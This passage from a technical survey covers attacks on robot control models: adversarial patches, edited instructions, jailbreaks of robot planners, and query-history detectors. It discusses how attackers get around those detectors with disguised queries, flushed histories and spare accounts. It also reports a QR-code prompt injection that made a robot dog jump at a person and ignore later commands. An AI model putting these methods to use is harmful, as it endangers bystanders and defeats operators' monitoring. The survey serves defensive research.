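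This trial counts as 300 queries, nearly all of them similar, if the defender counts images, but only one if the defender counts encounters. A query budget or alarm threshold for a robot therefore means little unless the unit is specified.

Behaviour is also noisy, so a single failure is weak evidence that an attacker's patch works. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenVLA, an open model that researchers often use as a test target, failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks with no patch in view and 39.5% with an ordinary, harmless picture in the patch's place. Even a perfect patch, which would always cause failure, would make a single failure only about 2.5 times as likely as the harmless picture does. Five failures in a row would be convincing, because a harmless picture would cause them only about 1% of the time.

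Small improvements are much harder to detect, and methods that estimate a gradient depend on them. Distinguishing a 39.5% failure rate from a 49.5% one takes about 380 trials of each patch by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is). At 30 seconds a trial, this comparison would take more than six hours, so an attacker on the street does better to make large changes and look for obvious effects.

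A screen would let the attacker show a new pattern every tenth of a second, or 300 in one pass. That would increase the number of inputs but not the amount of feedback, because the attacker would still have only one stretch of behaviour to learn from.

### Budgets in hours and days

The same budget takes 300 times as long at one physical trial every 30 seconds as it does at ten policy calls a second.

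| Query budget | At 10 policy calls a second | At one physical trial every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 83 hours |
| 200,000 | 5.6 hours | 69 days |

The largest budget is close to that of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which allows 100 updates of 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries in total. The number of times the model runs depends on what counts as a query, because the attack tests each candidate patch on a batch of camera images so that the patch works in more than one scene. If a query means one candidate and the batch holds 16 images, as in the paper's timing tests, the model runs about 3.3 million times. At ten runs a second, this would take 91 hours.

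The times in the physical column apply only if the robot is always available. The person outside the flats gets one pass a day, so 100 trials would take more than three months. But ten people, each testing a different robot from the same fleet, could run 10,000 trials in a little over eight hours, with only 1,000 on any one robot.

A search that takes tens of thousands of queries is practical against a hosted policy or a copy of one, but close to hopeless against a robot on the street. Attackers can run a search of a few dozen queries in any of these settings, and the street attacks known so far seem closer to that size.

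### Traffic cones on driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo. The car would turn on its hazard lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The group posted videos, and by late August the US public broadcaster NPR was reporting dozens of such stops.

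The activists didn't need many queries to find this attack. Even if they had first tried thirty other objects, one every 30 seconds, that would have taken fifteen minutes. Anyone who had watched a video could then repeat the attack on either company's cars without any search.

A cone may not fool the model the way an adversarial patch does. A car that finds an unexpected object on its bonnet has a good reason to stop, so the cars may have been working as designed. A detector may then find only the same successful input repeated. A maker could still notice dozens of cars stopping with a cone on the bonnet, but only after the attack had worked on all of them.

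An attacker can't use a cone to make a robot arm move in a chosen direction, or to do so unnoticed. Goals like these probably require a search, and an attacker with a choice would run it where nobody is watching.

### Attackers with their own copy

When the attacker searches on a copy, the defender sees none of the search queries, only the finished attack. The times in the table also stop being much of an obstacle. A hundred simulators running in parallel could do the 69 days of trials in about 17 hours, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients and skip most of the guessing.

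The attack's success then depends on how close the copy is to the target. The copy may be exact, if the robot runs a published model unchanged. More often, the robot's maker has trained the model further on its own data or uses a different design. Several groups have measured how well attacks still work despite such differences. They mostly use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and count how often the arm completes its task.

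*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes UPA-RFAS, a method for making patches using OpenVLA as the surrogate model. The method pushes the model's internal features, the numbers that represent an image, as far as possible from their normal values. It also draws the model's attention to the patch and gives the patch a meaning that conflicts with the instruction. It does not target the surrogate's action output, because that part differs most between models.

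Their argument for why this should transfer rests on an assumption about the two models. If a fixed matrix $A$ converts the surrogate's features into the target's, apart from an error that a patch can change by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\;\geq\;\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the surrogate's features, $\Delta g$ is the change in the target's, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction. If that factor is 0.5 and the error is 1, a change of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a change of at least 4 in the target. But if the models have only some directions in common, the factor can be close to zero and the guarantee disappears. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the other model's features, and they describe what the models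 share as a low-dimensional subspace. That makes transfer plausible, but it doesn't show that the bound is useful for these models or that a change in features will produce a wrong action.

In the experiments, transfer depended heavily on how closely the models were related. The patch cut the task success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, from 98% to 6%. It cut the success rate of π0, a VLA with a different architecture and training data, only from 92% to 86%.

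Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that every VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch suppresses the features of the real arm and imitates an arm, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. Even an unoptimised picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16% to 66%, while random noise raised it to 27%. The same picture had almost no effect on most versions of UniVLA and CronusVLA. The optimised patch made nearly every task fail on all the OpenVLA versions and about three quarters fail on UniVLA, but only about a fifth on CronusVLA.

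An attacker may not even need a VLA to practise on. Makers usually build a VLA by training a public vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to output actions instead. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker only that public ancestor and a set of robot images with instructions. Their patch distorts the ancestor's description of the scene and hides the evidence for the object the instruction names. It reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 33% and UniVLA's from 93% to 46%. Both models were built from Prismatic-7B, and this shared ancestor may also be why Fu and colleagues' patch transferred so well from OpenVLA to UniVLA.

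| Study | Patch made on | Tested on | Success with no patch | With random noise | With the attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 98% | – | 6% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97% | – | 44% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | – | 86% |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | Three other OpenVLA versions | 71% | 66% | 0% |
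| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | UniVLA | 95% | 93% | 26% |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenVLA | CronusVLA | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA | 69% | 49% | 33% |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | UniVLA | 93% | 68% | 46% |
| Pang and colleagues | PaliGemma-3B | π0.5 | 97% | 95% | 94% |

In Pang and colleagues' test, random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's success by 20 percentage points (see the random noise column), and a blank grey square did the same. They placed patches at random, so a patch could cover something the robot needed to see. An attacker could therefore cause more than half of the drop in OpenVLA's success without any attack method. Lu and colleagues avoided covering objects, but they give no noise figures for these targets. When *Hidden in Plain Sight* retested their method on π0-FAST, a variant of π0, the robot failed 26% of its tasks, compared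 with 21% when shown a harmless picture.

### When transfer fails

Pang and colleagues also tried patches from less closely related models on OpenVLA. A patch made on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same underlying language model but a different image encoder, left OpenVLA with 44% success. A patch made on PaliGemma, which differs in both, left it with 49%, the same as noise. Sharing the language model was not enough for the patch to transfer well, and the image encoder seems to matter more.

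Making patches on a model's ancestor doesn't guarantee success either. Patches made on PaliGemma had hardly any effect on its descendant π0.5, a later model in the π0 family. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters, and π0.5 produces its actions by refining a noisy plan in several steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. They tested only one model with both properties, so they can't tell which of them matters. An older attack, made on OpenVLA with full access to it, did more damage to π0.5 than the PaliGemma patches did, reducing success to 83% in the attack's best case.

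A model can still be vulnerable to direct queries when attacks transfer to it poorly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* made π0-FAST fail every task using direct queries. An attacker whose copy is too different from the target has to query the target itself, and a query history would record those queries. A maker that only lightly fine-tunes a popular open model gets much less of this benefit.

The attacker also cannot know in advance how well a patch will transfer. Fu and colleagues' patch made one version of UniVLA fail every task and another version with the same architecture fail only 25%. A careful attacker would therefore make several patches on the copy and try each a few times on the real robot. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which each patch took about 6,000 queries to make on one driving model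 and was then tested in five trials per scenario on each of the others. At 30 seconds a trial, the search would take 50 hours on the street, while the five trials would take two and a half minutes. Those five trials are the only part of the attack that the defender might detect.

The attacker can also compensate by using a larger patch. When Lu and colleagues enlarged a patch made from real photographs from 5% to 10% of the image, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 62% to 21%. Enlarging the patch requires no queries, but it makes the patch easier for people to notice.

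There is little evidence from physical robots. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a real robot arm, and the patch made every run fail. Pang and colleagues used only simulations and still photographs. Since query monitoring misses an attack built on a copy of the model, they argue that defenders have to detect it from the input itself or from the robot's behaviour.

### What a compromised robot would expose

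A maker can keep its model's weights private, but at least some of a robot's software ships with the robot. In *UniBLEed*, published on 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme describes how he gained root access to a Unitree G1 humanoid over Bluetooth. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, confirms that a nearby attacker needed neither a password nor pairing. The entry covers the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2.

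The attack could reach the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that this gave the attacker control of the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. Laflamme also says the attack can spread from one G1 to another, though he tested this on only two robots in one room.

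An intruder with this much control can tell the robot to stop, so they don't need to mislead it with a sign. For the kind of attack considered here, the robot is more useful as a source of information about others like it. The intruder could presumably copy any unencrypted model stored on that computer and record camera images alongside the commands that followed. They might also be able to feed the policy their own images. Li and colleagues list an existing attack, HitM, that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. An intruder who could previously see only the robot's behaviour would then have exact inputs and numerical outputs, as with a hosted policy, but without a host to log them. How much they gain depends on where the policy runs, because root access to the walking computer doesn't automatically expose a model on a second computer or a remote server.

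Unitree has closed much of this route. One step of the attack relied on a cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user, and in July 2026 Unitree added a check that the user owns the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. The ownership check does not stop attackers from studying a robot they have bought. One costs about $20,000, according to Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026).

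A buyer can start experimenting on a robot without breaking into it. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1*, a guide to the open robotics software LeRobot, explains how to control the robot remotely, train policies for it and test them in simulation. A policy trained this way is only a surrogate for whatever another owner runs, so the limits of transfer still apply. Knowledge of the robot's other software may transfer better. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that an earlier Bluetooth flaw affected the G1, the H1 and two robot dogs because they share firmware.

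Unitree is not unusual. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, about half had a confirmed fix.

An intruder with root access to the computer where a robot stores its query history can also delete or rewrite those past inputs. Only records already uploaded to the maker's servers are out of reach.

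## Experiments that probe robot policies by querying them

Several research groups have searched for weaknesses in robot policies by querying them, sometimes with millions of model calls. The large searches queried models on a computer rather than a moving robot. The groups' budgets are hard to compare because some count calls to the policy, others count simulator steps, and one limits how many characters the attacker may change.

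### A patch made with 204,800 queries

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced the DURA attack in August 2026. The attacker picks an action, such as standing still, and searches for a patch that makes the policy output it. DURA tries many candidate patches and measures how close each comes to producing that action. It then averages the results to estimate which change to the patch would help most, much as NES does with a classifier's scores.

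The candidates come from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. This limits the search to fairly natural-looking pictures instead of all possible pixel patterns. The default budget is 204,800 queries, or 2,048 for each of the 100 updates.

The paper's attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task, including runs that would have failed anyway. For OpenVLA on the simulated LIBERO tasks, the failure rates were:

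| LIBERO task group | No patch | Ordinary patch | NES search on pixels | DURA | DURA, "physical" patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3% | 27.0% | 43.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Object | 11.6% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 96.0% | 70.0% |
| Goal | 20.8% | 26.0% | 30.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Long | 46.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% | 79.3% |

The last column also comes from simulation. For the "physical" patches, the researchers ran the search on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested the resulting patches on the LIBERO versions. The 79.3% therefore comes from patches transferred from one version of the model to another.

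DURA raises the failure rate about 46 percentage points more than an ordinary picture does. On the long tasks, the difference is only 7 points, since an ordinary picture causes 67% of runs to fail and the "physical" patch 74%. If each figure comes from 100 runs, as in the paper's measurements of the robot's actions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The NES search had the same 200,000-query budget as DURA but changed pixels directly. Its patches were barely more effective than an ordinary picture, and were less effective on two of the four task groups. A long search can evidently produce an almost useless patch, so the number of queries doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the result is.

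### Why 49% is weak evidence

The researchers also tried smaller budgets. With 128 queries per update, or 12,800 in total, the robot failed its task in 49% of runs. That is less than 10 points above the average failure rate with an ordinary picture, and confirming a gap that small takes nearly 400 runs of each patch. With the NES search, the failure rate was between 40% and 48% at every budget. The budget test counts only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the attacker got the particular action they wanted.

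The same test reaches 100% at 2,048 queries per update, although the main results average 86.0% at that budget. Only the Spatial group reaches 100% in the main results, so the budget test may have used that group alone. If so, 49% would be a real but modest effect, because an ordinary picture caused 27% of runs to fail in that group. The budget test did not include an ordinary picture for comparison, so we can't confirm this.

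For the full budget, the paper does measure how often the robot takes the chosen action. OpenVLA took it in 67.3% of steps with a DURA patch and 25.0% without one. This is better evidence of control than the failure rate, but the paper again gives no figure for an ordinary picture, and a robot confused by an unfamiliar object might also often stand still.

### The printed patch

The physical test used one Franka robot arm and one task, putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the researchers put a printed patch in the camera's view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This repetition makes a coincidence unlikely, but it does not give a success rate, and the researchers did not show the arm an ordinary picture for comparison.

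The search had run on a model beforehand, so the arm itself never received the 204,800 queries. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the printed patch came from the query search or from DURA's white-box version. The arm's behaviour is good evidence that a patch can still work when printed and seen under real lighting, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could achieve with queries alone.

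DURA remained largely effective against simple image clean-up. OpenVLA still failed 90% of its runs even with very strong JPEG compression. The paper cites AdvQDet, a detector for query-based attacks, but doesn't test any defence of that kind.

### Editing the instruction

An attacker can also vary the words a policy receives. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to edit a robot's instruction so that the robot fails, takes longer than necessary or breaks safety limits. The attacker sees whole runs in a simulator and gets feedback after each one on whether the task failed, how many steps the robot took and how often it collided or used too much force. Someone watching a real arm could see the failure and time the run, but could hardly measure the forces.

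SABER allows the attacker up to four editing operations and 200 changed characters per run. This limits how conspicuous the edit is, but not the number of queries. The attacker practised on π0.5 with 28 tasks and eight starting situations for each, trying several edits in each situation. The paper's main text gives no total, but the practice must have taken at least several hundred runs.

Wu and colleagues then tested the trained attacker on 12 new tasks, five times each, against six VLAs. The VLAs' average success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. It fell by 16.7 points on π0.5, which the attacker had practiced on, and by 26.7 points on π0, which the attacker had never queried. A record of π0's queries would have contained only the final edited instructions.

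The training may not have been necessary. The commercial model GPT-5 mini, with the same editing tools but no such training, lowered success by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for SABER. That is a difference of about one failure over 60 runs. The gain in stealth was clearer, with SABER changing 76 characters per run, averaged over the three goals, and GPT-5 mini changing 169.

The results are hard to interpret because the samples are small and an edit may change what the instruction means. Each VLA had only 15 runs in each task group, so one failure lowers the success rate by 6.7 points, and several of the reported drops are exactly that large. SABER's tools can swap a word or an object's attribute, and the scoring penalises large edits rather than changes of meaning. If an edit turns "red mug" into "blue mug" and the robot fetches the blue mug, the run counts as a failure even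 though the policy followed the edited instruction. This might partly explain why success fell by 48.9 points on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction specifies the task, but by 8.9 points on the Spatial and Object groups.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for attacks that edit a robot's instruction. The edited instruction must still read as the original command and must not mention the attacker's task. The robot must then complete the attacker's task and fail the original one. In the paper's leading example, a stray letter in the word "stove" makes a robot arm put a bowl on a plate instead.

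On nine VLAs, the attack worked in 82.8% to 97.5% of eligible episodes, with typical edits of two to five characters. An episode was eligible only if the policy could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. OpenVLA could do the attacker's task in 69.4% of episodes, so the attack's 91.8% success rate against it amounts to at most 64% of all episodes.

### Why recorded images are not enough

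Searching for an edit like this takes more than showing the policy a set of recorded images. Each action changes what the camera sees next, so a new instruction leads the robot into situations that the recordings don't contain. Puthumanaillam and colleagues express this as a bound on how far the robot ends up from a path that reaches the attacker's goal:

$$\delta_K\;\leq\;L_u\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\alpha^{K-1-k}\,\epsilon_k$$

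Here $\delta_K$ is the distance from that path after $K$ decisions. The term $\epsilon_k$ is the gap between the action the robot takes at decision $k$ and the action that would serve the attacker in the same situation. $L_u$ limits how strongly an action can change the robot's situation, and $\alpha$ limits how fast an existing difference can grow from one decision to the next.

If $\alpha$ is 1.1 and a task takes 20 decisions, an error in the first decision counts about six times as much as one in the last. The errors must also be small in the situations the edited instruction produces, and the attacker can find those situations only by running the instruction. The researchers therefore use policy calls to rank candidates and full runs to test the best ones. Policy calls are quick, whereas each full run on a physical robot would take as long as the task.

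Allowing larger edits to the instruction reduced the number of policy queries per success. An attacker can therefore use fewer queries by accepting a less convincing instruction, so a defender who looks only for unconvincing instructions or only for long searches will miss some attacks.

The edits also worked on a real SO-100, a small robot arm, after the researchers trained several VLAs to operate it. The arm's success rate on the original tasks fell sharply when it received the edited instructions.

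The most effective defence tested replaces each instruction with the nearest one on a list of approved commands, without using a query history. On π0.5, this reduced attack success from 95.1% to 7.4% while keeping 94.2% of the policy's normal performance. Correcting the instructions' spelling instead reduced attack success to 31.8%. An approved list suits a warehouse arm with a few dozen jobs better than a household robot that people talk to freely. An attacker who searches for attacks with the filter in place may also succeed more than 7.4% of the time.

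### Replacing real steps with imagined ones

With a robot, it matters whether a query makes anything move. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) count the two cases separately. A victim query sends the policy an image and gets back an action. An environment query carries out one step in the environment, which is always simulated in their experiments.

The targets are agents that learned to act from images by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The attacker trains a network that slightly alters every image the agent receives, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. To use this on a robot, the attacker would need to alter images between the camera and the policy, which a sign or patch in the street can't do. The attacker also needs to know the reward after each step. A deployed robot doesn't normally report this, so the attacker would have to devise their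 own measure.

SEBA reduces environment queries by learning a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward from earlier images and actions. The attacker adds four predicted steps for every real one. Training the attack took 160,000 environment queries with the world model and 800,000 without it, and the attack was about equally strong in both cases.

Both versions made 800,000 queries to the victim policy. The world model can predict what happens after an action, but the attacker still has to query the policy to learn which action it would take. At ten steps a second, using the world model would cut the time on a physical robot from about 22 hours to four and a half. A company hosting the policy would still receive all 800,000 queries, many with images generated by the world model.

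| Attack | Training: environment queries | Training: victim queries | Victim queries per step during the attack | Reward, Cheetah Run | Reward, Reacher Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 859 | 871 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 0 | 202 | 183 | 871 |
| SimBA | 0 | 0 | 400 | 52 | 3 |
| OPTIMAL | 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 272 | 593 |
| SEBA | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |

All the attacks in the table were limited to the same size of change to the image. The Square Attack did not change the reward on Reacher Hard, so changes of this size do not automatically harm the agent. This partly makes up for the lack of a random-noise comparison.

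The Square Attack and SimBA, both designed for attacking classifiers, start a new search on every image. Against a robot that acts ten times a second, the Square Attack would need about 200 queries before each move, or 2,000 a second. After about 4,000 steps, it would exceed SEBA's total budget for querying the victim. SEBA makes all of its queries before the attack, so a defender who starts recording only when the robot begins to misbehave would miss them.

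Huang and colleagues also steered single parts of the agent's action. They chose a range covering a tenth of the possible values and pushed the action into it 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. They don't report how often the action falls in that range without an attack, which could be often for a joint that usually moves in the same way.

### Talking a robot into it

Attacks on language planners work with far fewer queries. RoboPAIR, from 2024, was an early automated method for writing jailbreaks, which are requests that get a robot's language model to break its safety rules. One language model writes a request and revises it based on the target's answer.

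Penn ASSET's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* lists three targets. The researchers had full access to Dolphins, a driving model, and partial access to the software of the Jackal, a wheeled robot. With the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, they could only send prompts and read the responses. Their attack, RoboPAIR, worked on all three. It was adapted from PAIR, a chatbot attack whose paper has "twenty queries" in its title, which gives a rough idea of how many queries such attacks need.

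Makers have had two years to respond to RoboPAIR's success in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google DeepMind released an open test called ASIMOV-Jailbreak on 10 November 2026 and reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model. If the other 0.5% were the independent chance of success on each attempt, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and an even chance within 139. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer. RoboPAIR's success is therefore weak evidence about current models, but attackers who can keep trying have some chance against even a very resistant model.

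Attackers can also put instructions into what the robot sees or hears. A team called BT6 showed this on a Go2 at the security conference Black Hat USA in August 2026. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read a QR code with instructions to run up to a person and jump at them. Phrases spoken near its microphone could also make it more aggressive. BT6 used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models and reached them only through the robot's camera and microphone.

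BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the spoken phrases, which helps link the change to the attack. Antipov reports neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested the same kind of attack more systematically, with 100 runs of each variant on five language models that control robots. With 100 runs, a measured success rate of 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

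In principle, an attacker who uses a readable instruction doesn't need to search for wording that works, because the model can interpret the instruction the first time. BT6 may still have tried several wordings first. If they did so on Google's servers, Google could have a record of the attempts, but a bystander's robot would scan only one QR code. BT6 also describes cases in which earlier input makes the robot ignore or delay later commands, so it may not obey an owner who notices the attack and tells it to stop.

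### The studies compared

| Attack | Attacker's access | Queries | Comparison | Result | Physical test | History-based detector running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURA | Images and instructions in, actions out | 204,800 per patch | 23.5% of runs fail with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary one | 86.0% fail | One task on a Franka arm | No |
| SABER | Edited instructions, full simulated runs | Several hundred practice runs or more, then one run per attack | 93.9% success with unedited instructions | 73.3% success | None | No |
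| Redirection by small edits | Edited instructions, full runs and policy calls | Fewer when larger edits are allowed | Policy can do both tasks when asked plainly | 82.8–97.5% of eligible episodes | SO-100 arm | No, only text clean-up |
| SEBA | Every camera image, plus actions and rewards | 160,000 environment and 800,000 victim queries, none during the attack | Reward of 859 on Cheetah Run | Reward of 2 | None | No |
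| RoboPAIR | Prompts and responses, with more access to two targets | About 20 for the chatbot attack it adapts | – | Worked on all three targets | Jackal and Go2 | None reported |
| BT6 demonstration | Speech and QR codes | Not reported | Behaviour before and after the signal | Aggressive behaviour, no rate given | Go2 | None reported |

As far as the studies report, nobody was trying to detect the attackers whose query budgets appear in the table. Some of the searches would have been easy to spot. Within each update, DURA pastes 2,048 versions of a patch into the same set of camera images, so everything outside the patch stays identical from one query to the next. A host that compared incoming images would probably notice this by the end of the first update, after 1% of the budget. SABER's practice runs would be harder to recognise because they consist of short, readable instructions for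 many different tasks. A robot that sees BT6's QR code for the first time has no earlier query to compare it with.

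## Detecting an attack from the history of queries

A stateful detector automates the comparison of incoming images that would probably have exposed DURA's search. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe the general design, which has these parts:

- A feature extractor turns each input into a shorter description, such as a list of numbers or hashes.
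- A distance measures how different two descriptions are.
- A store keeps the descriptions of past queries.
- A threshold sets how close a new query may come to the stored ones.
- A response follows when a query is too close, such as refusing to answer or closing the account.

The choice of threshold affects harmless users as well as attackers. If $H$ is the feature extractor and $\tau$ the threshold, then for a single comparison the detection rate and the false positive rate are

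$$\alpha^{\text{det}}=P\big(\|H(x)-H(x+\delta)\|\leq\tau\big)\qquad \alpha^{\text{fp}}=P\big(\|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\|\leq\tau\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the random step that an attacker adds to an image $x$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two harmless inputs. Raising $\tau$ raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. A detector can therefore work well only if an attacker's steps are much smaller than the usual differences between harmless inputs.

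The chance of a false match also grows with the number of stored queries. If any two harmless inputs have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a harmless query compared with a million stored ones has a 63% chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent.

### Distance to the 50 nearest queries

Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account. They chose not to compare images pixel by pixel, because a slight rotation or change in brightness can produce a large pixel distance between two pictures of the same thing. Adding 0.05 to every colour value of a small CIFAR-10 image moves it by an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.77. Pixel comparison would also require the service to store every image its users send.

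Instead, they train a similarity encoder, a small neural network that turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training data include pairs of similar images, made by rotating, shifting, cropping or brightening a picture, and pairs of different images. The encoder learns by minimising

$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\big)$$

where $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a similar pair, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ those of a different pair. The first term pulls similar images together. The second pushes different images apart until their squared distance reaches $m^2$, which Chen and colleagues set to 10. A different pair at a squared distance of 4 adds 6 to the loss, and one at 12 adds nothing.

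For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history and averages their distances. It raises an alarm if the average is below the threshold. The paper's false positive rate of 0.1% applies to the training images, sent in random order. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms. The paper acknowledges that a real service may need a lower rate.

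Averaging over 50 neighbours is a compromise. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold, which forces the attacker to spread queries further apart, but this benefit levels off at around 50 and the first possible alarm comes later.

### Why the measure is accounts lost

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong label while keeping the change to the image within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. NES took about 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack took about 14,720 queries and triggered 288.

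Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the detector doesn't change the model's answers. In the experiment, each attack continues after an alarm as if the attacker had opened a new account, so the number of detections is the number of accounts the attacker would lose. The defence is useful only if accounts are expensive or hard to get.

The detector clears the history after each alarm, so it needs 50 new queries to compare with and one more to trigger the next alarm. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, who used the same detector against attackers who repurpose someone else's model for a different task, write this as a limit on the number of detections $D$ from $Q$ queries:

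$$D\leq\left\lfloor\frac{Q}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

With $k=3$, the earliest possible alarms in ten queries come at the fourth and eighth, so there can be at most two. With $k=50$, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries allow about 288 alarms and NES's 325,200 allow about 6,376. The measured numbers are nearly the same, so almost every alarm came at the first opportunity.

For these two attacks, the number of detections is the number of queries divided by 51. An attacker who needs fewer queries loses fewer accounts, and one who needs at most 50 loses none. RayS needs a median of 328 queries on ImageNet, so an attacker using it would lose about six accounts. When the attacker can see scores, the Square Attack needs a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3, so at least half of its successful runs would finish before this detector could raise an alarm.

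### Disguised queries and their price

Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector with a method they call query blinding. The attacker alters each image before sending it, for instance by changing its brightness, so that successive queries look less alike. The model usually gives the altered image the same label as the original, so the attacker can still infer the original's label. In the strongest version, the attacker trains an auto-encoder, a network that redraws each image, to produce copies that look very different from one another but keep the original's label.

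| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Search on a surrogate trained with queries, untargeted | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

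The best targeted attack still triggered 97 detections. The surrogate attack triggered fewer, but it rarely succeeded, even though any wrong label counted as a success. The disguise explains only part of the improvement over ordinary NES, because Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of queries NES uses for each score estimate from 50 to 2. The number of queries per detection is a better measure of the disguise's effect, and by that measure the auto-encoder made each account last nearly three times as long.

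The learned encoder was important. When the detector used plain pixel distances instead, NES with the auto-encoder triggered only 12 detections. The encoder has to stay secret, because an attacker who had it could train the disguise against it. An attacker can still learn a little from which accounts get closed, which Chen and colleagues estimate at about 5.6 bits per account. They suggest delaying closures to make this harder.

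They also estimate how much money or time an attacker with a single account would need to avoid detection altogether. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the best attack costs about $20 without the defence. If the service keeps each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 harmless ones before each expected alarm to replace the stored history. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500. If the service instead keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for them to expire, but 97 waits would take more than a year.

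The estimate assumes that the attacker knows when an alarm is coming, which favors the attacker. However, the attacker can instead open 97 accounts, which is cheaper than flushing if each account costs less than about $15.

The defence covers only attacks that start from a particular image. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier misclassifies 8% of ordinary images, so an attacker who will accept any error would find one after about 13 tries. The person outside the flats is closer to this kind of attacker, since any sign that stops the robot will do.

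The detector can't catch transfer attacks, so it is combined with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made using several other models. This reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the model's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

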